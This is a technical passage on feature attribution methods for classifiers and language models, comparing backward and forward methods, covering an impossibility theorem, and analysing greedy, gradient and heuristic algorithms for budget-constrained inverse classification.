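Gradients fail on decision trees and random forests because the output changes only in jumps. The gradient is 0 almost everywhere and doesn't exist at a jump. Integrating gradients along a path doesn't help, because the average of zeros is 0. The attributions add up to 0 instead of the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline.

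Baehrens and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating a smooth approximation of the classifier. They estimated the probability of a class at any point as the weighted share of training points that the classifier assigns to that class. The weights follow a bell curve, so closer points count more. They chose the width of the curve so that the approximation's predictions matched the classifier's as often as possible. The classifier can label as many new points as the approximation needs, but fitting it takes care when there are many inputs.

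They tried this on a classifier that assigns a flower to a species based on the four most similar flowers in its training data, so its output is also a step function. It separated *Iris versicolor* from two other species with 4 errors in 50 test cases. The gradients of the imitation showed that petal length and width mattered most. Their effects ran in opposite directions for the two other species, because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. But these gradients describe the imitation, and a wider bell curve would smooth over thresholds that the original has.

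### Where backward and forward results differ

If the score is linear, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *k*, replacing input *i* with 0 lowers the score by *wᵢxᵢ*. Multiplying the input by its gradient gives the same value, as do integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zeros. The plain gradient, *wᵢ*, differs only in that it measures the change in score per unit of input.

The example is not linear, and the results diverge:

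| Method | Score: *a*, *b*, *c* | Probability: *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4, 0, 0.5 | 0.280, 0, 0.035 |
| Integrated gradients | 4, 0, 0.5 | 0.716, 0, 0.089 |
| Removal of one input | 0.4, 0, 0.5 | 0.033, 0, 0.043 |
| Shapley value | 2.2, 1.8, 0.5 | 0.397, 0.356, 0.053 |

The gradient and removal give slightly different values for *c*, 0.035 and 0.043, because the logistic curve gets steeper as the score falls from 2.5 to 2. They differ much more on *a* because *a* interacts with *b*. As *a* decreases, the score falls at a rate of 4 only until *a* reaches 0.9. Below that, the score depends on *b* instead and stops falling. Removal reduces *a* to 0, past this point. Integrated gradients shrink *a* and *b* together, so the score depends on *a* throughout.

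Second derivatives, which measure how one rate changes as the inputs change, can capture some of this. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds them to attributions for language models and reports the best results on five measures among the methods it compares. They would not help with *b*, though, because the score in the example consists of flat planes that meet at a crease, and its second derivatives are 0 everywhere except on the crease.

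*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a gradient is a fair substitute for the effect of removing an input only if the model is roughly linear over the change the user has in mind. It adds that nothing in ordinary training makes a model linear in this way, and that the user may have no way to tell whether it is. This last claim seems too strong, since anyone who can run the model can make the change and compare the result with the gradient's estimate. Doing so for every input takes a lot of computation, however, and already gives the user the forward influence.

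A backward pass is impossible on a model that a company offers only through an online interface. Forward methods still work on such a model, but a long text requires many runs.

Researchers are trying to reduce the number of runs needed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs suffice to approximate the effect of leaving out each part of a text, assuming the model's behaviour is stable. *Jevidence* (2026) uses measurements of these effects to learn how to combine a model's attention weights, which govern how much each position in a text draws on the others.

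### Measured comparisons on language models

Researchers usually test attributions for text by removing the tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attributions and checking whether the output changes a lot, or by keeping only those tokens and checking whether it changes little. Both tests are forward measurements, so a forward method that removes tokens in the same way has an advantage.

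*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of backward and forward methods. Huang and Chan used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and five data sets: two of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), one of "why" questions about stories, and one of biographies. The backward methods were the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The forward methods were Value Zeroing, which sets a token's internal representation to zero, and ReAGent, which replaces words with plausible alternatives from a second model.

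Huang and Chan first had to fix the existing test, which removed each token with a probability that depended on its attribution. Methods with higher average attributions therefore kept more of the text. On one set of film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 when the test was meant to keep the important words, while DeepLIFT kept 20 and scored 0.087. Huang and Chan rescaled the attributions so that every method kept the same expected share of words, and averaged the results over shares from 5% to 95%.

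With this correction, the backward methods did about as well as Value Zeroing when the important words were kept. They averaged 0.500 to 0.505 on one model and 0.458 to 0.467 on the other, while Value Zeroing scored 0.495 and 0.463. ReAGent scored 0.459 and 0.419, though Huang and Chan ran it with reduced settings because it is slow. Random attributions scored 0.427 and 0.365.

When the important words were removed, the backward methods scored highest on the first model, with 0.864 to 0.887, but their lead comes entirely from BoolQ, where the scores are several times as large as elsewhere. Value Zeroing and ReAGent scored 0.766 and 0.761, slightly below the 0.779 of random attributions. Averaged over the four data sets other than BoolQ, Value Zeroing scored highest with 0.568, against 0.542 to 0.552 for the backward methods. On the second model, all six methods scored between 0.490 and 0.517,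 and random attributions scored 0.499. These results don't support a general ranking of backward and forward methods.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, found much larger differences among backward methods. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on completing factual statements (Known 1000), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) and judging film reviews (IMDb). Their summary score is the probability of the correct next token when only the top tokens are kept, minus its probability when they are removed, so higher is better.

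| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was close to random, and integrated gradients were much better. The new method did best. It traces the output token back through a linearised copy of the network in one forward and one backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues did not include a method that removes tokens one at a time. They think running the model separately for each component is faithful but takes too much computation.

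Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDb reviews, but their results for the plain gradient conflict. In Huang and Chan's test of keeping important words, the plain gradient came within 0.02 of integrated gradients on IMDb with either model. One difference is that Jantsch and colleagues removed or kept a fixed number of top tokens, while Huang and Chan removed tokens at random with probabilities set by the attributions. Huang and Chan's procedure therefore depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as the order of the tokens, while Jantsch and colleagues' procedure depends only on the order.

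Changing how tokens are removed can reverse which of two attribution methods scores better. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared gradient and attention attributions on seven language models and four English classification tasks. They kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat the random sets 86.4% of the time with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement, while gradients scored about 83% with both.

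With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random tokens, and most of these involved gradients. In some film reviews, the gradient gave the most weight to words such as "a" and "movie" rather than "gorgeous". Gradients also produced the best result, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on the sentence task, and still reached 90.1% with replacement. Using only one removal method and a raw score would have hidden most of this. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting both removal methods and treating a gap between them as uncertainty.

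Other recent comparisons provide less evidence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) tested two gradient methods and several forward methods on six small models, but with only seven prompts. The paper's own forward score averages over every token in the vocabulary instead of using a chosen replacement value, and weights each token by its probability under the model in that position. This averaging takes hours of GPU time.

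*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effects of removing tokens, on Gemma-4-E4B-it and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was lower when it included every token, probably because most tokens have attributions near 0 and noise determines their order. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that, on a hate speech data set, integrated gradients picked out explicit slurs but missed words that mattered because of their context. Both results suggest that integrated gradients are more reliable for finding a few dominant words than for ranking the rest.

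### An impossibility theorem

Better averages in such tests don't guarantee that an attribution answers a particular question about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values alike. It concerns methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output over the baseline.
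- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one input moves a limited distance from its present value. For instance, does the output rise or fall as the input increases? The user sees only the attribution and has to choose between the two answers. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test and judge it by its worst case over all the models the user might be facing. They prove that

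true positive rate ≤ false positive rate

Here a "positive" is the answer "it falls". The test is no more likely to give this answer when it is true than when it is false, so the test is no better than a coin toss.

A model with one input shows why. With a baseline of 0, completeness forces the attribution to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(0). Suppose one model is *f*(*x*) = *x*, and another rises in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.1 at *x* = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both return 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so both give the input an attribution of 1 at *x* = 1. Yet around that point, the first model's output rises with *x* while the second's falls. The general proof applies the same method to more inputs, keeping the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changing the model further away so that the attribution takes any desired value.

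The theorem therefore requires the baseline to put some weight outside the range of changes the user cares about, which leaves room for the bend. The possible models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, a condition that moderately sized neural networks meet. Finally, the user must have no other information that narrows down the model. For example, if the user knows that the model is linear, the attribution reveals how the output responds.

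The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. For small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes an input that affects the output from one that doesn't. Methods that are both complete and linear lack this guarantee, however small the changes, because their values also depend on the model's behaviour near a distant baseline.

A worst case over all models may have little to do with the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied specific models. They show that for a very simple family of curves, *αxⁿ* − *x* with a random *α*, a complete and linear attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time, for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. For changes of up to 10% of an input's range, they asked whether raising the input would increase the output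 more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all.

Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The theorem therefore matters in practice, at least for questions about moderate changes near the case. By definition, the attributions divide up the difference from the baseline, and these results don't show that they do so incorrectly. The error is to read them as something else. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment.

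*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate limit, which it presents as bleaker because it holds for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs instead of single inputs, which would suit the two redundant tests in the example.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest going back to the model and running it on many altered cases. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in an input, then *n* random trials within a distance *δ* detect an effect of size *ε* with a probability of at least

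1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))*ⁿ*

and never report an effect that isn't there. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect an effect of one input with a probability of 92%. For ten pixels that may change together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

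## From influence to recommended changes under a budget

Even a perfect list of attributions would not give Patient 29 a plan for lowering the predicted risk. Inverse classification is the optimisation problem of finding the changes that lower this risk most within a budget. Sensitivity methods solve it approximately, using forward or backward influence to choose the changes step by step.

### Inputs, costs and budget

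Lash and colleagues divide the inputs into three groups. Unchangeable inputs, such as age, keep their values. Directly changeable inputs, such as diet, are those the patient can choose. Indirectly changeable inputs, such as blood glucose, change in response to what the patient does, but the patient can't set them directly.

A separate model, *H*, predicts the indirectly changeable inputs from the other two groups. Lash and colleagues use kernel regression. To predict a patient's blood glucose on a new diet, it averages the blood glucose of training patients, giving more weight to those whose diet, age and other inputs are similar. Without *H*, the classifier would evaluate an unlikely patient with the new diet but the old blood glucose. An earlier method by Chi and colleagues calculated such side effects only after choosing the changes. *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework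 for smooth classifiers* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016) includes them in the optimisation, so an improvement in blood glucose counts in favour of the diet that causes it.

Let *u* stand for the unchangeable inputs, *d* for the present values of the directly changeable ones, and *z* for the changes to *d*. The problem is to

minimise *f*(*u*, *H*(*d* + *z*, *u*), *d* + *z*)

subject to *φ*(*z*) ≤ *B* and *lowᵢ* ≤ *dᵢ* + *zᵢ* ≤ *highᵢ* for every *i*

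Here *f* is the predicted probability of the unwanted class, *φ* is the total cost of the changes, and *B* is the budget. The bounds *lowᵢ* and *highᵢ* keep each input within a reasonable range. Lash and colleagues give two cost formulas:

linear: *φ*(*z*) = Σ*ᵢ* [*cᵢ*⁺ max(0, *zᵢ*) + *cᵢ*⁻ max(0, −*zᵢ*)]

quadratic: *φ*(*z*) = Σ*ᵢ* [*cᵢ*⁺ max(0, *zᵢ*)² + *cᵢ*⁻ max(0, −*zᵢ*)²]

The price *cᵢ*⁺ applies to increases in input *i*, and *cᵢ*⁻ to decreases. With linear costs, every further unit of change costs the same. With quadratic costs, the cost grows with the square of the change, so smoking ten fewer cigarettes a day costs four times as much as smoking five fewer. An expert, the patient or both can set the prices and the budget.

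Changes in the harmful direction, such as eating fewer vegetables, usually take no effort. "Hard-line" bounds forbid them, while "elastic" bounds allow them without using any of the budget. Hard-line bounds make sense when experts know which direction is beneficial, because with elastic bounds a chance pattern in the training data could produce a recommendation to eat fewer vegetables.

A plan can also make the patient unlike anyone in the training data, in which case the predicted probability is unreliable. Lash and colleagues therefore count the training cases close to the changed case and measure how much the predicted probability varies among its nearest neighbours. A plan is less trustworthy if the changed case has few close neighbours or if their predicted probabilities vary widely.

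The budget normally applies to a single case. *Inverse Classification with Limited Budget and Maximum Number of Perturbed Samples* (2020) instead aims to change the class of as many cases as possible within the budget.

The best plan is easy to compute for a linear classifier, but finding it for a highly nonlinear one is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Practical methods therefore produce a good plan that may not be the best one.

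### Pushing one input at a time

Lash and colleagues propose two forward methods under the name Local Variable Perturbation (LVP). The best-improvement version, LVP-BI, works as follows:

1. Push one directly changeable input as far as its bounds and the budget allow, update the indirectly changeable inputs with *H*, and run the classifier.
2. Undo the push, and do the same for each of the other directly changeable inputs.
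3. Accept the push that lowers the probability most.
4. If some budget remains, repeat these steps from the changed case.

The first-improvement version, LVP-FI, tries the inputs in random order and accepts the first change that lowers the probability by any amount. It usually needs fewer model runs for each accepted change, but its plan can differ between attempts.

Lash and colleagues describe the later rounds as double-feature and triple-feature perturbations. The steps above are based on the interpretation that each round adds one more input to the plan. Testing new pairs of inputs together would require many more runs but could find changes that work only in combination.

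Such combinations matter in the example with two redundant laboratory tests, *a* and *b*, and a weak separate sign, *c*. Suppose the budget allows two removals. LVP-BI first removes *c*, which has the largest individual effect and lowers the probability from 0.924 to 0.881. It then removes *a*, which lowers the probability to 0.832, while removing *b* would still have no effect. The best plan is to remove *a* and *b*, which lowers the score to −1.5 and the probability to 0.182. LVP-BI misses this plan because removing either test has little or no effect while the other remains.

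LVP-FI sometimes finds the best pair by luck. In the first round it is equally likely to accept *a* or *c*, because removing *b* doesn't help. If it accepts *c*, only removing *a* can help in the second round, and the probability ends at 0.832. If it accepts *a*, removing either *b* or *c* helps, and it takes whichever comes first. With a new random order in each round, it reaches 0.182 in one attempt out of four and 0.832 in the other three, an average of about 0.67.

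LVP-BI used five runs here, not counting the original prediction. Testing all three pairs would have taken three runs and found the best pair. Exhaustive testing quickly loses this advantage as problems grow. Choosing 10 of 22 inputs to remove takes LVP-BI 175 runs, while testing every set of 10 would take 646,646.

### How far to push

In the printed algorithm, the length of a push is

min{*B*/*cᵢ*, *highᵢ* − *dᵢ*}

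For an input that should decrease, the distance to the lower bound replaces the second term. The first term fits linear costs, because a change of *B*/*cᵢ* units at a cost of *cᵢ* per unit uses exactly *B*. But Lash and colleagues otherwise use quadratic costs in the same paper, and the largest change within the budget is then √(*B*/*cᵢ*). With *cᵢ* = 1 and *B* = 4, the printed formula allows a change of 4 units, which costs 16, although the budget covers only 2 units. With *B* = 0.25, it allows only 0.25 units, although the budget covers 0.5. The difference has no effect if the input reaches its bound first.

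Pushing an input to the limit of the budget also leaves nothing for the others, so the plan includes several inputs only if the earlier ones reach their bounds before the budget runs out. Under quadratic costs, this can be wasteful even when the inputs don't interact. Suppose two inputs each have a price of 1 and lower the score by 1 per unit, and the budget is 1. Pushing one input by a full unit lowers the score by 1, while pushing both by 0.71 costs the same and lowers it by 1.41. With *m* such inputs, spreading the budget evenly lowers the score √*m* times as much as spending it all on one.

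### Stepping against the gradient

Projected gradient descent changes all the directly changeable inputs together, in many small steps. It needs a differentiable *H* and a classifier with a usable gradient, which excludes decision trees and random forests. The backward pass goes through both models, so the rate for each input includes its side effects. Suppose one more portion of vegetables a day directly lowers the score by 0.1 and also lowers blood glucose by 2 units, and each unit lowers the score by another 0.2. The rate for vegetables is then −0.1 − (2 × 0.2) = −0.5.

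If *g*(*z*) is the predicted probability under plan *z*, each step computes

*z*_new = Proj(*z* − *η*∇*g*(*z*))

The gradient ∇*g*(*z*) comes from a backward pass, and the step size *η* sets how far the plan moves against it. If the result exceeds the budget or a bound, the projection, Proj, replaces it with the closest plan that satisfies the budget and the bounds. The printed algorithm of Lash and colleagues projects before subtracting, which could leave the new plan over budget. *Gradient Methods for Submodular Maximization* (Hassani, Soltanolkotabi and Karbasi, 2017) uses the usual order, projecting after the step, for the equivalent problem of maximizing a function.

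The form of the projection depends on the costs. With linear costs, it reduces every planned change by an amount proportional to its price and drops any change that would shrink past zero. With quadratic costs, it divides every planned change by a number that increases with its price. In both cases, a bisection search finds the smallest reduction that meets the budget. Suppose a step would change two inputs by 1.5 and 0.3, each input has a price of 1, the budget is 1, and no bounds limit the changes. The projected changes are 1 and 0 with linear costs, and 0.98 and 0.20 with quadratic costs. Linear costs therefore favour plans with few changes, which may be easier to follow.

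In the example, the method finds the redundant pair, *a* and *b*. The budget is 2, lowering an input by 1 uses 1 unit of the budget, and no input can go below 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers *a* by 0.028 and *c* by 0.0035, a tenth of their rates, and leaves *b* unchanged. The fourth step lowers *a* to 0.869, below *b*, which is still 0.9. The score now depends on *b* instead of *a*, so the fifth step lowers *b* to 0.861. *a* is then larger again, so the sixth step lowers it. From then on, *a* and *b* fall almost together because each step lowers whichever is larger.

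When the budget runs out, *a* and *b* are both near 0.06, and *c* has fallen by about 0.22. From then on, the projection cuts all three reductions by the same amount after each step. The cut is larger than *c*'s step, so *c* rises again and frees part of the budget for *a* and *b*. The plan settles near *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.9, with a probability of about 0.175. That probability is slightly below the 0.182 of the best pair of removals, because lowering *b* from 0.9 to 0 leaves 0.1 of the budget for *c*.

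Part of the advantage comes from partial changes. With a budget of 1, the method would lower *a* and *b* to about 0.45 each, bringing the probability down to 0.574, while the best single removal brings it down only to 0.881. Partial changes are not possible for inputs that are either present or absent.

Lash and colleagues cite a theorem that the method converges to a stationary point, a plan that no small change within the budget improves at any appreciable rate. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps. The theorem requires a gradient that changes at a limited rate and a step size small enough for that rate. It does not cover the example, whose gradient jumps where *a* equals *b*. With a fixed step size, the plan there keeps moving slightly around the best point.

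A stationary point can also be useless. In the flat-topped network of Shrikumar and colleagues, projected gradient descent never moves if it starts with both inputs equal to 1, although lowering both far enough would lower the output. LVP-BI also stops at that starting point unless it tests changing both inputs together.

### When choosing one change at a time is safe

LVP-BI is a greedy algorithm, meaning it always takes the best next step without planning ahead. Its reliability is easiest to analyse when each change is made in full or not at all. Let *F*(*S*) be how much the score falls after making all the changes in a set *S*.

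If the score is additive, a change lowers it by the same amount regardless of which other changes are made. With equal costs and a budget for *k* changes, the best plan is the *k* changes that lower the score most, and the greedy algorithm picks these. It makes the same choices if it compares probabilities, because a lower score always means a lower probability. The decreases in probability are not additive, however, because the logistic function is nonlinear.

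A weaker condition is diminishing returns, or submodularity. It requires that a change *e* never achieves more when it comes after additional changes. For any set *A* contained in a larger set *B* that does not include *e*,

*F*(*A* ∪ {*e*}) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* ∪ {*e*}) − *F*(*B*)

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that with equal costs, the greedy algorithm then achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reduction. The result also assumes that no change ever raises the score. *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Feldman and Nutov, 2020) notes that no efficient algorithm can guarantee appreciably more.

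The proof uses the gap between the best possible reduction and the reduction so far. Making all *k* changes of the best plan now would close this gap. Under diminishing returns, their separate effects add up to at least their joint effect, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of the gap by itself. The greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Each round therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the previous gap, and *k* rounds leave at most (1 − 1/*k*)*ᵏ* of the original. This bound is 1/4 for two changes and approaches 1/e ≈ 0.37 as *k* grows.

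The greedy algorithm can miss the best result. Suppose a score counts four warning signs and the budget allows two changes. One change clears the first two signs, another clears the last two, and a third clears the first and the last. Each clears two signs, so the greedy algorithm may start with any of them. If it starts with the third, its second change can clear only one more sign, for a total of three, whereas the other two changes together clear all four.

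The guarantee does not hold when changes have different costs. Choosing by total effect, as LVP-BI does, can use a whole budget of 10 on one change that lowers the score by 1.1, when the same budget would have covered ten changes that lower it by 1 each. Choosing by effect per unit of cost can also fail. With a budget of 10, it picks a change that costs 1 and lowers the score by 0.2 over one that costs 10 and lowers it by 1, and the remaining budget of 9 is then too small for the larger change.

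Feldman and Nutov analyse several remedies. One is to choose changes by effect per unit of cost, then switch to the best single change if that is better. In the worst case, this achieves between 42.7% and 46.2% of the best possible reduction. Running the greedy method from every possible pair of changes restores the full 63% guarantee, but for *n* possible changes the running time grows with *n*⁴. Costs may also interact. For example, giving up smoking and changing one's diet together may take more effort than the two changes would take separately. *Submodular Maximization under Supermodular Constraint* (2026) studies the guarantees of greedy methods for such costs.

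*Continuous Submodular Maximization* (Feldman and Karbasi, 2020) comes closer to LVP, because its algorithm raises one continuous input at a time under a linear budget. Each step chooses the input and distance that give the most improvement per unit of budget. Apart from small numerical errors, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach a fraction of the optimal value equal to 1 − 1/e minus the largest share of the budget that any single input can use. If no input can use more than a tenth of the budget, that fraction is at least about 53%. The guarantee does not apply to LVP-BI, which always pushes inputs to the limit and compares total effects.

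Projected gradient descent has a guarantee too. Hassani and colleagues prove that if the rate at which any change improves the output never increases as the changes grow, every stationary point achieves at least half of the best possible improvement. They also show that a stationary point can achieve only half.

### Increasing returns

The example violates diminishing returns. Removing *b* alone doesn't change the score, but removing it after *a* lowers the score by 3.6. Removing both tests lowers the score by 4, ten times the sum of their separate effects.

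Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measure how far a problem departs from diminishing returns. Their submodularity ratio, *γ*, compares the sum of the separate effects of some changes with their joint effect, and takes the worst case over the relevant sets. If *γ* is at least 1 for all sets, the problem has diminishing returns. If it is between 0 and 1, the problem is weakly submodular, and the greedy algorithm still achieves at least

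1 − e^(−*γ*)

of the best reduction. This is 39% for *γ* = 0.5. In the example *γ* is 0.4/4 = 0.1, so the guarantee is less than 10%. LVP-BI actually lowers the score by 0.9 out of a possible 4, or 22.5%.

Das and Kempe developed the ratio to study variable selection in linear regression, where greedy algorithms worked much better on strongly correlated data than earlier theory could explain. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extended the approach to a broad class of other objectives. These results don't show that a particular classifier has a high *γ*. Computing the ratio exactly requires the joint effects of many sets of changes, which the greedy algorithm is meant to avoid computing.

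A result about random order in *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) is relevant to LVP-FI. The paper studies algorithms that see each item once and must keep or discard it. For weakly submodular problems, it proves that no such algorithm with limited memory has a useful guarantee if the items arrive in the worst possible order. The paper's own algorithm does have a useful guarantee if the order is random. When used to choose 5 of 30 image regions to explain a neural network's classification, it produced explanations similar in quality to those of LIME, a popular method, about ten times faster.

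However, their algorithm accepts an item only if its effect exceeds a threshold, while LVP-FI accepts any improvement, no matter how small, so it can use the whole budget on trivial changes. The guarantee is also less than 2% of the best value, even when *γ* is 1. The speed of LVP-FI and the quality of its explanations are better reasons to use it.

*Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) proves that when a problem always has increasing returns, the greedy algorithm achieves at least a fraction 1 − *κ* of the optimal effect. To compute *κ*, divide the effect of each change on its own by its effect after all the other changes, take the smallest of these ratios, and subtract it from 1. If all the effects are additive, *κ* is 0 and the greedy algorithm is optimal. In the example, removing *b* achieves 0 on its own and 3.6 after the other removals, so *κ* is 1 and the guarantee is 0. The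 paper also shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee appreciably more than 1 − *κ* unless P = NP, though a different search method may still do well on particular classifiers.

Redundancy causes increasing returns only when the aim is to remove evidence. If all three inputs start out removed, restoring *a* raises the score by 4 and then restoring *b* adds nothing, so the returns diminish. A greedy algorithm that restores two inputs picks *a* and then *c*, which recovers the entire original score. When a high score needs two pieces of evidence together, restoring them has increasing returns and removing them has diminishing returns. Removing either one is enough to lower the score, so a method that removes one input at a time will detect the drop.

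## Heuristic search over feature changes

LVP-BI misses the best plan for the two redundant tests because it scores each change by how much it adds to the changes already made. A heuristic search can evaluate whole plans. It can run the classifier on a case with both *a* and *b* removed, get a probability of 0.182, and keep that plan without first finding a benefit from removing *b* alone. Some searches also keep a change that doesn't help by itself and combine it with others later. The simplest searches don't keep such changes and choose changes one at a time, much as LVP-BI does.

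### Hill climbing with local search

Lash and colleagues propose three search algorithms that all make random changes in the same way. Each algorithm picks one directly changeable input at random and adds an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the input's standard deviation in the training data. It then projects the plan to fit the budget and the bounds, which shrinks a plan that exceeds the budget, and uses *H* to update the indirectly changeable inputs.

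Hill climbing with local search improves a single plan:

1. Make 15 copies of the current plan and add one random change to each.
2. Project each copy and run the classifier on it.
3. If the best copy has a lower probability than the current plan, it becomes the current plan. Otherwise, keep the current plan.
4. Repeat for 300 rounds.

Ordinary hill climbing would accept the first copy that helps. The printed algorithm also adds the best plan to the inputs' current values instead of their original values, so it would count earlier changes twice.

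With hard-line bounds, about half of the random changes in the first round go in a forbidden direction, and the projection cancels them. In later rounds, such a change can help by undoing part of an earlier change and freeing some of the budget.

### The genetic algorithm and its hybrid

The genetic algorithm works on 15 plans at a time, called the population. With the settings Lash and colleagues chose, it runs as follows:

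1. Create 15 plans. For each one, draw a number between 1 and the number of changeable inputs, make that many random changes, and project the result.
2. Run the classifier on all 15 plans, and store the best plan found so far.
3. Select the six plans with the lowest probabilities as parents.
4. Pair the parents and cross each pair. Crossing picks a random position in the list of inputs and exchanges everything from that position on, which gives two children. The six parents make three pairs, and the algorithm draws four more pairs at random from the same six, for a total of 14 children.
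5. Mutate some of the children by adding one random change, and project them all.
6. Carry over one plan from the old population, and repeat from step 2 with this plan and the 14 children.

Unlike hill climbing, the genetic algorithm changes several inputs at once from the start. With 22 changeable inputs, a starting plan draws changes for eight or nine inputs on average, although hard-line bounds cancel about half of them. The chance that the carryover step picks a plan is proportional to 1 minus the plan's predicted probability, so poor plans can also survive. A plan at 30% is less than twice as likely to survive as one at 60%.

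The mutation rate is apparently 0.30, but the formula as printed leaves each child unmutated with that probability, so it would mutate 70% of the children.

The third algorithm, a hybrid, replaces mutation with local search. It tries six random single changes on each child and keeps the best one if it improves the child. It runs for 150 rounds.

| Method | Rounds | Model runs per round | Model runs per case |
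|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing with local search | 300 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | 300 | 15 | 4,500 |
| Genetic algorithm with local search | 150 | 15 × 6 = 90 | 13,500 |
| LVP-BI, 6 inputs | up to 6 | 6, then 5, and so on | up to 21 |
| LVP-BI, 22 inputs | up to 22 | 22, then 21, and so on | up to 253 |

The figures for the search algorithms come from the formulas of Lash and colleagues. A stricter count for the hybrid is about 14,700 runs, because the algorithm also has to run each child before it can tell whether a change improves that child. LVP-BI needs at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 runs if it uses each of *n* inputs once. The two input counts in the table match the student and heart disease data on which Lash and colleagues compared the methods. Depending on the algorithm, the searches use about 18 or 53 times as many runs as LVP-BI with 22 inputs, and more than 200 or 600 times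 as many with 6 inputs.

### Escaping a plan that no single change improves

Suppose that hill climbing can only remove or restore one whole input at a time, that the budget allows two removals, and that the search has already removed *a* and *c*. The probability is now 0.832. Removing *b* would exceed the budget, restoring *c* would raise the probability to 0.891, and restoring *a* would raise it to 0.881. No allowed step lowers the probability, so the search stops at the same poor plan as LVP-BI.

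A swap restores one input and removes another in the same step. Replacing *c* with *b* in the pair (*a*, *c*) lowers the score from 1.6 to −1.5 and the probability from 0.832 to 0.182. With *k* of *n* inputs removed, there are *k*(*n* − *k*) possible swaps. The example has 2, and removing 10 of 22 inputs gives 120, so testing every swap once takes far fewer runs than the searches in the table.

Statisticians also use swaps in a related problem, choosing which variables to include in a model. *Scalable Subset Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2025) explains that adjusting one variable at a time gets stuck more easily when variables are highly correlated, because several sets then fit almost equally well. Its algorithm alternates between these adjustments and swaps until neither helps. *Learning Sparse Classifiers* (2020) does the same for classifiers. *Fast Best Subset Selection* (2018) shows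 that requiring that no swap improves a set is stricter than requiring that no single adjustment does. Even so, a set that meets the stricter requirement isn't guaranteed to be the best one. A search that swaps one input at a time can still miss a plan that needs two new inputs at once.

The hill climbing of Lash and colleagues is less likely to get stuck than the version with whole removals, because the projection can partly reverse earlier changes to make room for a new one. Suppose the search has lowered *a* and *c* to 0, using up a budget of 2 units of change. A random change then lowers *b* from 0.9 to 0.4. The three changes now total 2.5 units, so the projection takes 0.17 off each of them. This leaves *a* and *c* at 0.17 and *b* at 0.57. The probability falls from 0.832 to 0.587, so the search accepts the new plan.

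Hill climbing gets stuck in the flat-topped network of Shrikumar and colleagues if both inputs equal 1. Lowering only one input, even to 0, leaves the output unchanged, and hill climbing accepts only improvements, so it rejects every such change no matter how many rounds it runs. The genetic algorithm can avoid this because one of its starting plans can lower both inputs.

The algorithm can also combine two partial plans by crossover. In the example, one parent might remove *a* and *c*, and the other only *b*. LVP-BI would reject removing *b* alone because that leaves the probability at 0.924. If the algorithm crosses the two parents between *a* and *b*, one child removes *a* and *b* but keeps *c*, which is the best plan. Only one of the three possible crossover positions produces this child, and the parent that removes *b* must first survive selection.

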